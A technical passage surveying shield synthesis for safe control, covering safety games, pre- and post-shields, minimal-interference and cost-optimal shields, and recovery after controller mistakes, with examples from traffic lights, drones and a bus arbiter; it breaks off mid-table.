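$$\exists u \;\, \forall c \;\, \exists x' : \;\, S(x') \text{ and } T(x, u, c, x')$$

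describes the states from which the environment can force the play into $S$ in one step. Starting from the unsafe states, the program repeats this and collects the results until it finds no new states. Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues (2015), in *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)*, describe this as the basic method of BDD-based tools. The states left over at the end are the winning region.

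BDDs can still become very large, and their size depends heavily on the order in which they test the bits. A BDD that checks whether two 20-bit numbers are equal needs about 60 nodes if it alternates between the bits of the two numbers. If it tests all the bits of the first number before any of the second, it needs more than a million, because it must have a separate node for each possible value of the first number. Tools therefore reorder the bits while they run. Jacobs and colleagues report that algorithms without reordering are usually not competitive.

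The formula $T$ can be too large, so Brenguier and colleagues avoid building it by substituting each latch's next-state function into $S$. With this and other optimizations, their tool handled circuits with several tens of latches and a few hundred logic gates. The plain fixed-point computation was their fastest version on most of the competition's benchmarks.

An engineer can also make the game smaller before solving it by leaving out features that don't affect safety. Suppose the drone's full model includes 30 possible delivery addresses and 20 possible temperature readings. If neither feature affects how the drone moves or whether it hits a building, then states that differ only in these two features are all winning or all losing. Leaving them out makes the model 600 times smaller and doesn't change which actions are safe.

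More care is needed when a feature does affect safety. If cold weakens the drone's motors, for example, the smaller model must allow every movement that could occur at any temperature. Brenguier and colleagues call such a model a conservative abstraction, because merging states can only give the environment more power. If the system wins the smaller game, it also wins the original, but if it loses, it might still win the original. Their method therefore also computes an optimistic approximation. If the system loses even that game, it loses the original too. If the two approximations disagree, the tool adds detail to the model and tries again.

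### When no shield exists

Sometimes the algorithm removes every state except the paradise state, which no play that respects the model can reach. Suppose the tank's valve must keep each setting for 50 seconds instead of three. Opening the valve can then add 100 litres before the system may close it again, so even a tank holding 1 litre could overflow. Keeping the valve closed forever can let the tank run dry. If the valve is already open, leaving it open can make the tank overflow, and closing it leads back to the choice between reopening it and letting the tank run dry. The system therefore loses from every level. With a minimum of 49 seconds, a winning region still exists, because opening the valve at 1 litre raises the level to at most $1 + 2 \times 49 = 99$.

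An empty winning region means that no controller can guarantee the rule against everything the model allows. A controller may still keep the rule in practice. A tank with a 50-second valve, for example, might run for years if the inflow and outflow never reach their limits at the wrong times. Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirements where possible, which for the tank could mean a shorter minimum time for the valve. Engineers can also change the equipment or measure it more precisely. If they can show that an open valve never raises the level by more than 1 litre per second, 50 seconds add at most 50 litres, and the winning region is no longer empty.

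In other cases the winning region contains many states but not the starting state. A tank with 2 litres whose valve closed one second ago is in $(2,q_e)$, and no shield can guarantee its safety. The rule and the model may both be fine, and the operator only has to fill the tank before switching the controller on. If only one starting state matters, a synthesis program can stop as soon as it finds that this state is outside the winning region. Jacobs and colleagues call the specification unrealizable in that case.

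The computation can also help engineers find the cause. Brenguier and colleagues note that when no correct system exists, a synthesis algorithm can return a winning strategy for the environment. For the 50-second valve, this strategy lets the water drain until the system opens the valve, then fills the tank at the maximum rate. An engineer can check whether the real inflow could behave like that. If it can't, the model is too pessimistic; otherwise, the engineer has to change the rule or the tank.

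## How does a shield change an action, and when is the change minimal?

Once an algorithm has computed the winning region $W$, a shield only has to check one step ahead. An action is safe if the next game state is in $W$, because the fixed-point computation has already accounted for everything that can happen later. Alshiekh and colleagues turn $W$ into a shield in two ways.

A pre-shield returns every safe action. In game state $g$, after observation $l$, its output is

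$$\lambda_{\text{pre}}(g,l) = \{\, a \in A \mid \delta(g,l,a) \in W \,\}.$$

The controller picks an action $a$ from this set, and the shield moves to the game state $\delta(g,l,a)$.

A post-shield receives the controller's action $a$ and returns a single action, written $\lambda_{\text{post}}(g,l,a)$. If $a$ is on the pre-shield's list $\lambda_{\text{pre}}(g,l)$, the post-shield returns it unchanged. If not, the post-shield returns a fixed action $a'$ from that list. The shield then updates its game state with the action it returned. Suppose the tank holds 3 litres, the valve is open and free to switch, and the controller proposes closing it. The shield keeps the valve open, so the safety automaton stays in $q_d$. If the shield used the proposed action instead, it would move to $q_e$ and treat the valve as closed.

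In the tank and drone games, the system moves first, so an action is safe only if it leads into $W$ for every move of the environment. A pre-shield for the tank gives lists like these:

| Game state | Situation | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| $(50,q_d)$ | half full, valve open and free to switch | open, close |
| $(50,q_b)$ | half full, valve open for one second | open |
| $(3,q_d)$ | nearly empty, valve open and free to switch | open |
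| $(94,q_a)$ | nearly full, valve closed and free to switch | close |

A pre-shield needs a controller that can choose from a list. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield also works with a finished policy that has no input for such a list. Neither definition helps if the system ends up outside $W$, where there may be no safe action. Könighofer and colleagues then recommend a fallback, such as braking, landing or allowing only the safest action available.

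### Letting the controller rank its choices

A post-shield for a valve with two settings has at most one safe replacement for an unsafe action, while one for a drone with four moves may have up to three. The definition by Alshiekh and colleagues allows any safe action as the replacement $a'$, since every safe action preserves the guarantee. Könighofer and colleagues suggest choosing an action similar to the one the controller proposed.

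The controller can also submit a list of actions $(a^1, \dots, a^k)$, ranked from most to least preferred. The shield executes the first safe action on the list and picks one itself only if every listed action is unsafe. Suppose the drone's controller submits north, east, south, and both north and east could take the drone into a building. The shield then executes south. If the controller had submitted only north and east, the shield would have had to choose between south and west with no information about which suits the delivery better.

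If the controller ranks all its actions, the result is the same as with a pre-shield whose controller always takes its highest-ranked safe action. With a shorter ranking, the shield makes more of the decision.

### What the proofs establish

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded controller never breaks the rule in an environment that fits the abstraction, and that the shield always leaves the controller at least one action. For a pre-shield that starts in $W$, both hold because, as shown earlier, every observation has a response that leads back into $W$. The list of safe actions is therefore never empty, and any action the controller picks from it keeps the play in $W$, where the rule can fail only after the environment has left the abstraction.

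The proof requires only that the controller pick from the list, so it also covers a controller that acts at random or tries to cause a crash. For a post-shield, the proof relies on the replacement action instead of the list.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove minimum interference by showing that any shield with the same guarantee must block the same actions. In the second MDP mentioned earlier, all successors that the abstraction allows are equally likely, so taking a blocked action would lead to a violation with positive probability, whatever the controller did afterwards.

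In the tank with whole-litre levels, if the controller closes the valve at 3 litres, the valve must stay closed for three seconds. Each second, the level either falls by 1 litre or stays the same, with probability ½ each. The tank therefore runs dry within three seconds with probability $(1/2)^3 = 1/8$, and the controller cannot prevent this without breaking the valve rule.

Like the size of the winning region, this minimality depends on the abstraction. The shield is proved minimal only among shields that guarantee the rule in every environment that fits the abstraction, so it may block actions that would be harmless in the real tank. A log of its interventions can therefore contain many false alarms even if the shield is minimal in this sense.

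The proof also covers only which actions a shield blocks, not which replacement a post-shield should choose. A poor replacement can lead to further interventions.

### Three meanings of "minimal"

A minimal shield could be one that intervenes least often, one that makes the smallest change each time, or one that makes the least change in total. Let $a_t$ be the action that the controller proposes at step $t$ and $b_t$ the action that the shield executes. Let $d(a,b)$ measure how different two actions are, with $d(a,a)=0$. The three quantities are

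$$
\underbrace{|\{t : a_t \neq b_t\}|}_{\text{number of interventions}}, \qquad
\underbrace{d(a_t,b_t)}_{\text{size of one change}}, \qquad
\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_t d(a_t,b_t)}_{\text{total change}}.
$$

For on-off outputs, a natural choice of $d$ is the Hamming distance, the number of outputs that differ. Changing a traffic light from green on both roads to red on both has distance 2. For real-valued actions such as a steering angle, the smallest change is to the nearest safe value. For the drone, $d$ can count quarter turns, so north differs from east by 1 and from south by 2.

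Suppose the drone's controller proposes north, but only east and south are safe. East leads into a narrow street, where the next four proposals are also unsafe and the shield must change each by 1. South leads to an open square, where every later proposal is safe.

| Replacement for north | Size of the first change | Interventions | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| South | 2 | 1 | 2 |

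A shield that always makes the smallest immediate change picks east and ends up with a total of 5 instead of 2.

In this example, south gives both the fewest interventions and the lowest total change, but these two goals can conflict. Suppose a shield for a drone fleet can prevent a collision either by redirecting three drones once or by redirecting one drone at two successive steps. If each redirection of a drone counts as 1, the first option takes one intervention with a total change of 3, and the second takes two interventions with a total change of 2.

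The best replacement may also depend on what the controller does next. Suppose both roads at the crossing have red, and a faulty controller then proposes green for both. The shield can fix this with one change, by turning either light red. If it leaves the highway green and the controller next proposes green for the farm road, the shield has to make a second change, because the rules require a moment of red for both roads in between. Leaving the farm road green would have required only one change in total. If the controller next proposes green for the highway, the totals are reversed. Because the shield must choose before the next proposal arrives, an algorithm that minimizes the total number of changes has to solve another game, this time with the controller among the shield's opponents.

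### The cheapest way to correct a fleet

Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems*, solved such games for groups of drones. Their shield reads the outputs of all agents and corrects one or more of them whenever the joint output would make a violation unavoidable. For a joint output $\sigma$ and its corrected version $\sigma'$, they propose two cost functions:

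$$
c_B(\sigma,\sigma') =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } \sigma=\sigma',\\
1 & \text{otherwise,}
\end{cases}
\qquad
c_{\#}(\sigma,\sigma') = \text{the number of agents whose output differs.}
$$

Summing $c_B$ counts interventions, while summing $c_\#$ counts redirected agents. An engineer can also assign a higher cost to redirecting one agent, so that the shield redirects other agents where possible.

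Bharadwaj and colleagues add up the cost over a deviation period, which begins when the shield changes an output and ends when it next leaves an output unchanged. A shield is locally optimal if it minimizes the worst-case cost of each deviation period. In the drone example, if all five unsafe proposals would come in a row, a locally optimal shield picks south. If a safe proposal would come after the first unsafe one, going east has a cost of only 1 in the current period, so the shield picks east and makes the other four changes later. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore recommend locally optimal shields for systems that rarely make mistakes.

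They also assume that the agents never produce more than $b$ wrong outputs in a row. Without this limit, the worst-case cost of a deviation period could be infinite whatever the shield does, and the costs couldn't be used to compare shields. Their algorithm first solves the safety game to find all safe corrections, then looks for the lowest-cost strategy among them, so the shield never chooses an unsafe action to reduce cost.

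The method was tested on two agents sharing a charging station in a grid and on three simulated drones in a warehouse. Each drone had 17 precomputed trajectories. The drones had to keep their distance, use the charging station one at a time, and avoid entering the same row of shelves together.

| Example | Limit $b$ | Game states | Time to find all safe corrections | Additional time to find the cheapest |
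|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 2 | 887 | 245 s | 67 s |
| Two agents | 5 | 3,456 | 245 s | 830 s |
| Three drones | 2 | 41,544 | 3,545 s | 3,019 s |
| Three drones | 5 | about 750,000 | 3,545 s | 9,822 s |

Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2019) criticize shields computed at design time because computing them requires considering every possible behaviour of every agent. *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* studies enforcement that changes the agents' behaviour during operation, when it detects a possible violation.

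Always making the smallest correction can be unfair. If two drones head for the same cell, redirecting either one prevents the collision, but a shield that always redirects the drone needing the smaller correction may keep it from ever delivering its package. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore construct fair shields. If a fair shield can choose infinitely often between a smallest correction that includes a certain drone and one that leaves it alone, it must leave that drone alone on infinitely many of those occasions. This requirement is weak, since a shield that redirects the same drone 999 times out of 1,000 still meets it.

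### Minimizing the long-run average

When mistakes keep occurring, the total cost of an endless run is infinite. Games with a mean-payoff objective use the average cost per step instead. For a sequence of costs $c_1, c_2, \dots$, the mean payoff is

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} c_t .$$

The limit inferior is defined even if the averages don't converge. If the drone meets the situation above once every 100 steps, choosing east gives a long-run average of 0.05 per step, and south gives 0.02. If the situation occurs only once, both long-run averages are 0.

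Likewise, if a crash carries a penalty of a million points but happens only once, its contribution to the average shrinks to zero as the system runs indefinitely. A mean-payoff objective therefore cannot replace a safety rule, but an engineer can require both.

In 2019, Avni and colleagues used mean-payoff games to build shields for learned traffic-light controllers. Their shields have no fixed list of forbidden actions. Unlike an ordinary safety shield, which never changes a safe action, these shields may replace a safe command if that improves the traffic enough. They may also leave a poor command alone if the penalty for changing it would outweigh the benefit.

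Avni and colleagues give each run two scores. The behaviour score $\mathrm{Beh}$ is the average cost of the traffic situation, for example the difference in queue length between the two directions. The interference score $\mathrm{Int}$ is the average cost of changing the controller's commands, for example 1 per change. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets their relative weight. The value of a shield $S$ is

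$$\mathrm{val}(S) = \sup_{\chi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\,\mathrm{Int} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Beh}\big],$$

where $\chi$ ranges over all possible controllers. An optimal shield makes this value as small as possible.

Suppose one shield changes every tenth command and keeps the average queue difference at 3 cars, while another never intervenes and the average difference is 4. With $\lambda = 0.4$, they score $0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 3 = 1.84$ and $0.6 \times 4 = 2.4$, so the shield that intervenes is better. With $\lambda = 0.95$, they score 0.245 and 0.2, so the one that never intervenes is better. Avni and colleagues recommend a high $\lambda$ when the designer trusts the controller and a low one when the controller is poor.

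At each step of the game, the controller proposes a command, the shield accepts or changes it, and cars arrive at random. The controller is the shield's opponent because it may contain bugs, though Avni and colleagues admit that this assumption is crude, since the two usually have similar aims. The shield always has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state of the game, so it can be a lookup table. Finding that strategy is harder than solving a safety game, because nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games of this kind. Avni and colleagues used a method that improves a strategy round by round, which can take exponentially many rounds in the worst case but usually takes only a few.

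Combining the scores into one number also makes the problem easier. Avni and colleagues point out that no general algorithm is known for games that involve chance and two separate average costs. Even without chance, an optimal strategy may need unlimited memory.

### Traffic lights in simulation

Avni and colleagues trained a neural network to control all the junctions of a simulated city and put a copy of one shield at each junction. The shield's model recorded the length of the queue from each of the four directions, up to a maximum. The resulting table had 2,592 entries, took minutes to compute, and used about 60 KB, compared with 3 MB for the controller.

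On traffic like the controller's training traffic, the shield changed fewer than 10% of the commands for most values of $\lambda$. It never intervened when $\lambda$ was about 0.5 or higher. At $\lambda = 0.4$, it reduced the total waiting time, which surprised Avni and colleagues because the controller had trained on such traffic. They also simulated a rush hour that the controller had not trained for, and built shields that put more weight on the busy direction. With these shields, waiting times improved for most values of $\lambda$ below 0.7.

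One controller, trained on too little variety, worked well for about half of a simulation and then kept the main road at red, which froze traffic in the city. With a shield, the same controller recovered, and the shield changed only 20 commands in the whole run. The shield intervened because the growing queues increased the behaviour score, even though no one had written a rule against leaving a road at red forever.

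These results come from a simulator with a small number of junctions. The shield is guaranteed to be optimal only for its simplified model of the queues, and Avni and colleagues give no guarantee for waiting times in the simulated city or a real one.

*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, a 2020 follow-up, keeps the weighted average of two costs and again attaches local shields to controllers with a citywide goal.

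Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021), in *TEMPEST*, present a program that computes both safety shields and shields that minimize a mean payoff, which they call optimal shields. An engineer describes the game in a modelling language and requests an optimal shield with a line such as

$$\langle \text{Optimal} \rangle\, \langle\langle \text{shield} \rangle\rangle\, R^{r}_{\min=?}[S],$$

where $r$ is the cost and $S$ stands for the long run. To include interference, the engineer adds its cost to $r$ with a chosen weight. TEMPEST builds optimal shields only as post-shields. A pre-shield would have no interference cost to measure, because the controller makes its choice after receiving the list.

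On the traffic-light example, TEMPEST was orders of magnitude faster than the program of Avni and colleagues. Pranger and colleagues also tested it on warehouses with 6 to 60 shelves, whose games had 5,184 to 186,624 states. In these tests, the optimal shield penalized a robot for waiting at a blocked corridor and sent it on a detour once the penalty grew too large. Unlike TEMPEST, the earlier tool PRISM-games could solve such long-run games only if one player could always reach every part of the graph where play can remain forever.

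The shield minimizes only the weighted sum of the two costs, although Pranger and colleagues write that combining them guarantees maximal performance with minimal interference. Another shield may interfere less or achieve better performance, and changing the weight can change which shield is optimal.

### Costs that nobody wrote down

An interference cost compares the proposed action with the executed one, and it reflects the consequences of a replacement only if the model includes them. Suppose the drone's shield can replace north with either east or west. Both are safe, and each is a quarter turn from north, which gives a cost of 1. The cost of west is still 1 if it takes the drone low over a hospital at night. A ranked list of actions from the controller helps only if the controller has learned to avoid the hospital.

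In the traffic experiments, the shield intervened often at low values of $\lambda$, and total waiting time in the city increased. The shield balanced the queues at its own junction, as its score required, but its simple decisions were worse than the trained controller's. In another experiment, Avni and colleagues built a shield that gave priority to buses, with a behaviour score that penalised only waiting buses. At low $\lambda$, buses waited less but traffic as a whole waited longer. Avni and colleagues noticed both effects because they measured the city's total waiting time separately from the shield's score.

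## How should a shield behave after the controller has made a mistake?

The post-shield described earlier updates its game state with the action it executed, not the one the controller proposed. This works for the drone's policy, which picks each move from the cell it observes. But in 2015, Bloem and colleagues designed shields for hardware such as a traffic-light controller, which has its own timers and internal states. This controller receives no signal when a shield changes its output, so after a correction it continues as if its original output were showing at the crossing. The shield has no model of the controller, so it cannot determine the controller's internal state.

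Suppose the farm road has a green light and a faulty controller outputs green for both roads. Bloem and colleagues assume that the intended output was legal, so it was either rg (keep the farm road green) or rr (red for both). The table compares two shields when the intended output was rr and the controller then gives the highway a green light.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | rg | gg | gr | gr |
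| Shield that picks rg | rg | rg | rr | gr |
| Shield that picks rr | rg | rr | gr | gr |

Both shields obey the three traffic rules. The shield that picks rg has to intervene again at step 3, because the lights may not change directly from rg to gr. The shield that picks rr intervenes for only one step. Each shield changes two lights in total, but Bloem and colleagues count the steps at which the outputs differ, so rr is the better correction by their measure.

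### Tracking every legal explanation

The traffic-light automaton has the safe states H (highway green at the previous step), F (farm road green) and B (both red). When the controller outputs gg in state F, the shield needs a state from which to check the controller's next output. That state is F if the controller should have output rg, and B if it should have output rr.

Bloem and colleagues follow both possibilities at once. They use a subset construction, so each state of the resulting monitor is a set of states of the safety automaton. After gg in F, the monitor is in {F, B}. If no emergency vehicle is approaching, the next output has one of these effects:

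- The output gr is legal only from B, so the monitor moves to {H} and counts no new mistake.
- The output rg is legal from both states and leads to {F}.
- The output rr is legal from both states and leads to {B}.
- The output gg is illegal from both states, so it counts as a second mistake. The monitor then collects every state that a legal output could have led to, which gives {H, B, F}.

Bloem and colleagues describe this policy as "innocent until proved guilty". An output counts as a mistake only if it is illegal from every state in the set. The complete monitor, without an emergency, looks like this, with an asterisk for each mistake:

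| Current set | rr | gr | rg | gg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {H} | {B} | {H} | {H, B}* | {H, B}* |
| {F} | {B} | {F, B}* | {F} | {F, B}* |
| {B}, {H, B}, {F, B} or {H, B, F} | {B} | {H} | {F} | {H, B, F}* |

During an emergency, rr is the only legal output. Any other output is a mistake, but the monitor still moves to {B} because the controller had only one correct choice.

The table also shows why rr is always a good correction. Every set with more than one state contains B, and any output that is legal from H or F is also legal from B. If the shield corrects a mistake to rr, the actual lights are in state B, so the shield can pass on the controller's next output whichever explanation was right.

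The construction assumes that the controller's intended output was legal. A controller with corrupted memory might be in any state after a mistake. For such cases, Bloem and colleagues suggest a variant in which the monitor continues from all states of the automaton.

### A limit on the recovery

Other rules can require a longer recovery. Bloem and colleagues call a shield $k$-stabilizing if it differs from the controller for at most $k$ consecutive steps after a mistake, including the step of the mistake. In the example above, the shield that picks rr is 1-stabilizing. A 2-stabilizing shield may pick rg.

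A counter tracks the recovery. It starts at 0, jumps to $k$ after a mistake and then falls by one per step. Suppose $k = 2$ and the controller makes a mistake at step 10. The shield may change the outputs at steps 10 and 11. If the controller makes its next mistake at step 12 or later, a new recovery begins, but if it makes one at step 11, the shield enters a fail-safe mode permanently.

In fail-safe mode, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer has to follow the controller, so it could show red to both roads forever. The method therefore relies on the controller making at most one mistake in any $k$ consecutive steps. For $k=1$ this is no restriction because every recovery ends before the next step, so a 1-stabilizing shield can never enter fail-safe mode.

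### Acting before a violation is certain

This scheme is based on a general definition of minimum interference that uses two distance functions. An *output trace distance function* $d^\sigma$ compares the controller's outputs with the shield's. It is 0 for identical sequences, stays the same when the controller's next output matches the shield's, and increases when they differ. A *language distance function* $d^L$ measures how badly a trace violates the specification $\varphi$, and is 0 for every trace that satisfies it.

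Let $\sigma_I$ be the inputs, $\sigma_O$ the controller's outputs and $\sigma_O'$ the shield's outputs, and let $\sigma_I \| \sigma_O$ pair inputs and outputs step by step. Leaving aside rules that the controller is already known to satisfy, a shield is optimal if, for all inputs and all controller outputs,

$$
d^L(\varphi,\, \sigma_I \| \sigma_O') = 0
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
d^\sigma(\sigma_O, \sigma_O') \;\le\; d^L(\varphi,\, \sigma_I \| \sigma_O).
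$$

The equation expresses correctness. The inequality says that the shield's changes may be no larger than the controller's violation.

Bloem and colleagues use this definition to prove that an optimal shield cannot change an output before a violation by the controller is unavoidable (Proposition 1). Suppose the shield has changed an output while the trace so far could still be extended to one that satisfies $\varphi$. On that extension, $d^L$ is 0, but $d^\sigma$ is already positive and can never decrease, so the inequality fails.

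Another example in the same paper shows why the word "unavoidable" needs care. An automaton has states $r_0$ and $r_1$ and an unsafe state $r_x$. In $r_0$, the output $o$ should equal the input $i$. If they differ, the automaton moves to $r_1$, where the next input alone decides whether the run reaches $r_x$. Suppose input 1 leads to $r_x$ and input 0 leads back to $r_0$.

The winning region contains only $r_0$. In $r_1$ no violation has occurred yet, and none will if the next input is 0. But the shield can change only outputs, so in $r_1$ it can no longer prevent a violation. It therefore has to correct any output in $r_0$ that would lead to $r_1$, even though a violation might not follow.

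Taken literally, the definition rules out every shield for this automaton. If the shield corrects the output and the next input is 0, the controller's own trace may satisfy the rule, in which case the correction breaks the inequality. If the shield leaves the output unchanged and the next input is 1, the rule fails. "Unavoidable" must therefore mean that the environment can force a violation. Bloem and colleagues adopt this reading when they construct their shields, saying they consider the worst case over future inputs.

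The distances for $k$-stabilizing shields are also looser than the general definition, which requires every difference in output to increase $d^\sigma$. Here, $d^\sigma$ is infinite if the shield changes an output outside a recovery period, but stays at 0 for changes within one. $d^L$ becomes infinite when the shield enters fail-safe mode. The inequality therefore forbids changes outside recovery periods until the controller has made a second mistake too soon.

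### From the rules to a shield in five steps

The algorithm separates any critical rules that an engineer has already proved for the controller, perhaps by model checking, from the remaining ones. Let $V$ be the automaton for the proven rules, $R$ the automaton for the remaining ones, and $Q$ the automaton for all of them together.

1. **Violation monitor.** The algorithm solves the safety game on $R$ with the fixed-point computation to find its winning region. It then applies the subset construction and adds the counter and a fail-safe state. The monitor reads the inputs and the controller's outputs, and registers a mistake as soon as the controller leaves the winning region.
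2. **Validity monitor.** This is a copy of $V$ with one extra bit, which records whether the controller has ever broken a supposedly proven rule. If it has, the shield may do anything from then on, much as in the paradise state of the tank game. The extra freedom can make the shield smaller.
3. **Deviation monitor.** A machine with two states records whether the shield's last output differed from the controller's.
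4. **Product game.** The algorithm combines the three monitors with $Q$, which reads the shield's outputs. At each step the opponent picks an input and an output of the controller, and the shield responds with an output of its own. As long as the proven rules hold, the shield loses if it breaks a rule or if it changes an output while the counter is at 0.
5. **Solution.** The algorithm solves this safety game for $k=1$. If the shield has no winning strategy, it increases $k$ by one and tries again, up to a limit set by the user.

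The product game treats the controller as part of the opponent, so the shield works with any controller, including one that always gives the legal output that is hardest for the shield to handle after a correction.

Let $|R|$ and $|V|$ be the numbers of states of the two automata. The number of game states is at most

$$
\underbrace{\big((k+1)\cdot 2^{|R|} + 1\big)}_{\text{violation monitor}} \cdot
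\underbrace{2\,|V|}_{\text{validity monitor}} \cdot
\underbrace{2}_{\text{deviation monitor}} \cdot
\underbrace{|R|\cdot|V|}_{Q}.
$$

The graph has at most the square of that number of edges, and solving a safety game takes time linear in the size of the graph. This gives Bloem and colleagues their bound of

$$O\!\left(k^2 \cdot 2^{2|R|} \cdot |V|^4 \cdot |R|^2\right)$$

for a given $k$. The size of the controller does not appear in it. For the traffic light, $|R| = 4$ with the error state, and $|V| = 1$ because none of the rules has a proof. With $k = 1$, the game has at most 528 states. However, each additional state in $R$ roughly quadruples the bound, because $R$ appears in the exponent.

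### Traffic lights, a bus arbiter and common rule patterns

For the traffic light, Bloem and colleagues' tool produced a 1-stabilizing shield in a fraction of a second. After optimization, the circuit had 5 latches and 41 logic gates. Without the third rule, which requires a moment of red between greens, the shield needed only 3 gates and no memory.

Bloem and colleagues inserted two bugs into a textbook controller and attached the shield to it. The first bug made the lights change directly from rg to gr if the last car left the farm road at a particular moment. The shield changed that gr to rr, tracked both F and B for one step, and then passed on the controller's next output, which was also gr. The second bug kept the farm road's light green when an emergency vehicle approached, and the shield turned it red.

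A second test used an arbiter for AMBA, ARM's standard for connecting the parts of a chip. The arbiter decides which part may use a shared bus. Under one rule, no access may start until a locked burst of four transfers has finished. A burst ends after the bus has signalled four times that it is ready. The inserted bug made the arbiter count the first step of a burst even when the bus wasn't ready. The arbiter therefore started the next burst one step too early, and the shield blocked the start.

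After this correction, the arbiter's internal counter ran as if the blocked burst had started, and the arbiter made no new attempt until the counter had finished. The shield changed only one output, because the arbiter and the shield both gave "no start" for the next several steps. This is a perfect recovery as measured by $k$-stabilization, although the bus was idle during those steps.

Combining several of the arbiter's rules made synthesis much harder:

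| Rules combined | States of the automaton | Outputs | Smallest $k$ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 7.8 s |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 65 s |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 242 s |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 7 | unknown | over 1 hour |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | 6 | unknown | over 1 hour |

The number of states alone doesn't predict how long synthesis takes. Two of these automata have 12 states, but the one with three outputs took a tenth of a second, and the one with seven exceeded the time limit. Bloem and colleagues consider the time-outs unimportant in practice, because critical rules are often simple invariants whose automaton has a single state. But such rules would not need most of this construction, since the third traffic rule is the one that makes tracking necessary.

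They also tried ten common patterns of temporal-logic rules, adding a deadline wherever a pattern required something to happen eventually. The rule that $p$ must hold within 256 steps has an automaton with 259 states, and its shield took 33 seconds to compute and had 134 gates. Another pattern requires that after $q$, the event $p$ must occur before $r$ does. With a 16-step deadline, its automaton has only 18 states, yet synthesis took 377 seconds and the shield had 13,140 gates. With a 12-step deadline, synthesis took 5.4 seconds and the shield had 2,901 gates.

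The subset construction probably explains the difference. The controller can break the 256-step rule only by letting the last step pass without $p$, and that mistake has only one possible correction, so the monitor never has to track several. The pattern with $q$, $p$ and $r$ allows mistakes at many moments, and each may have several possible corrections, which the monitor has to track.

### When no limit exists

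For some rules, no finite $k$ works. Suppose a drone must choose one of two corridors on take-off and stay in it for the whole flight. If the controller's first command is invalid, the shield has to pick a corridor. The controller may then fly as if it had chosen the other one, and the shield would have to change every command until landing. A single mistake would cause an endless deviation, even though the rule is easy to satisfy with a controller written from scratch. Bloem and colleagues give an abstract version of this example with two output signals.

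Raising $k$ step by step can't reveal this problem, because each failure might only mean that $k$ is still too small. Bloem and colleagues describe a variant that replaces the counter with three values and solves a Büchi game, in which the shield wins if recovery periods end infinitely often. This condition alone would allow recoveries to keep getting longer, taking 2, 4, 8 and more steps. But a player who can win a Büchi game can always win with a strategy that needs no memory, and such a strategy finishes every recovery within a fixed number of steps. The algorithm therefore either finds a finite $k$ or proves that none exists.

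Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2016) encountered this limit in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* when they planned missions for an unmanned aircraft. A human operator gives high-level orders, a planning program turns them into waypoints, and the shield checks each waypoint before it reaches the autopilot. The operator and planner together act as the controller. Under the rules, the aircraft may fly only between directly connected waypoints and must leave a restricted zone within two steps.

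In their example, the aircraft is at waypoint 12, inside the restricted zone, and the planner orders it to stay there. The shield sends it to waypoint 15 instead. The planner continues as if the aircraft were still at 12 and orders it to 13. No direct route leads from 15 to 13, so the shield sends the aircraft to 14. If the operator then wants to return to 12, the shield has to deviate again. The aircraft may never catch up with the position the planner assumes, so no $k$-stabilizing shield exists.

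The operator isn't working against the shield, though. If the next order is to circle at waypoint 13, the aircraft can fly there from 14, which ends the deviation. Humphrey and colleagues' admissible shield makes use of this possibility. In states where the shield can force the recovery to end, it guarantees the smallest possible $k$, like the shields of Bloem and colleagues. In all other states, it picks a correction that ends the recovery as soon as possible for at least one future behaviour of the controller and the environment.

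The term "admissible" comes from game theory. One strategy dominates another if it never takes longer to recover and is faster in at least one case. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. To compute an admissible strategy, the algorithm solves the Büchi game and fixes a winning strategy wherever one exists. For the remaining states, it lets the shield choose the opponent's moves too and looks for the shortest way to end the recovery.

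An admissible shield makes no assumption about how often the controller makes mistakes. If the controller makes another mistake during a recovery, the monitor extends its set of possible states and continues without a fail-safe mode. The method does assume that the controller generally cooperates. If the controller doesn't, the shield still enforces the rules but may deviate from the controller's actions forever.

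Assuming cooperation also gives only a rough prediction of what a controller will do. Suppose neither of two corrections can guarantee recovery. The first could end the recovery after one step, but only if the operator gives an order that comes once in a thousand missions. The second would end it after two steps under almost any order. The shield chooses the first because the game contains no probabilities.

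Humphrey and colleagues tested their method on maps with 8, 15 and 31 waypoints. With the connection rule alone, synthesis took 0.52 seconds for 8 waypoints, 12 seconds for 15 and 122 seconds for 31. At best, the shields could recover within 3, 5 and 6 steps, respectively. On the 15-waypoint map, adding a rule to return home within ten steps of a low-battery signal increased synthesis time to 690 seconds. No test combined all six mission rules.

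The worst-case running time also exceeds the paper's stated bound of $O(2^{|Q|})$, where $|Q|$ is the number of states of the safety automaton. According to the proof, the game has on the order of $m = |Q|\cdot 2^{|Q|}$ states and up to $m^2$ edges. Solving a Büchi game takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of edges, which gives $O(|Q|^3 \cdot 2^{3|Q|})$.

### Mistakes that come in bursts

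A loose cable or electrical interference can corrupt several outputs in a row, and such a burst of errors sends a $k$-stabilizing shield into fail-safe mode. Wu, Zeng and Wang (2016), in *Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error*, show this in a small system with one input and two outputs. One rule in its specification forbids the output 11 when the input is 0. The controller makes mistakes at steps 3 and 4 and none afterwards.

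| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
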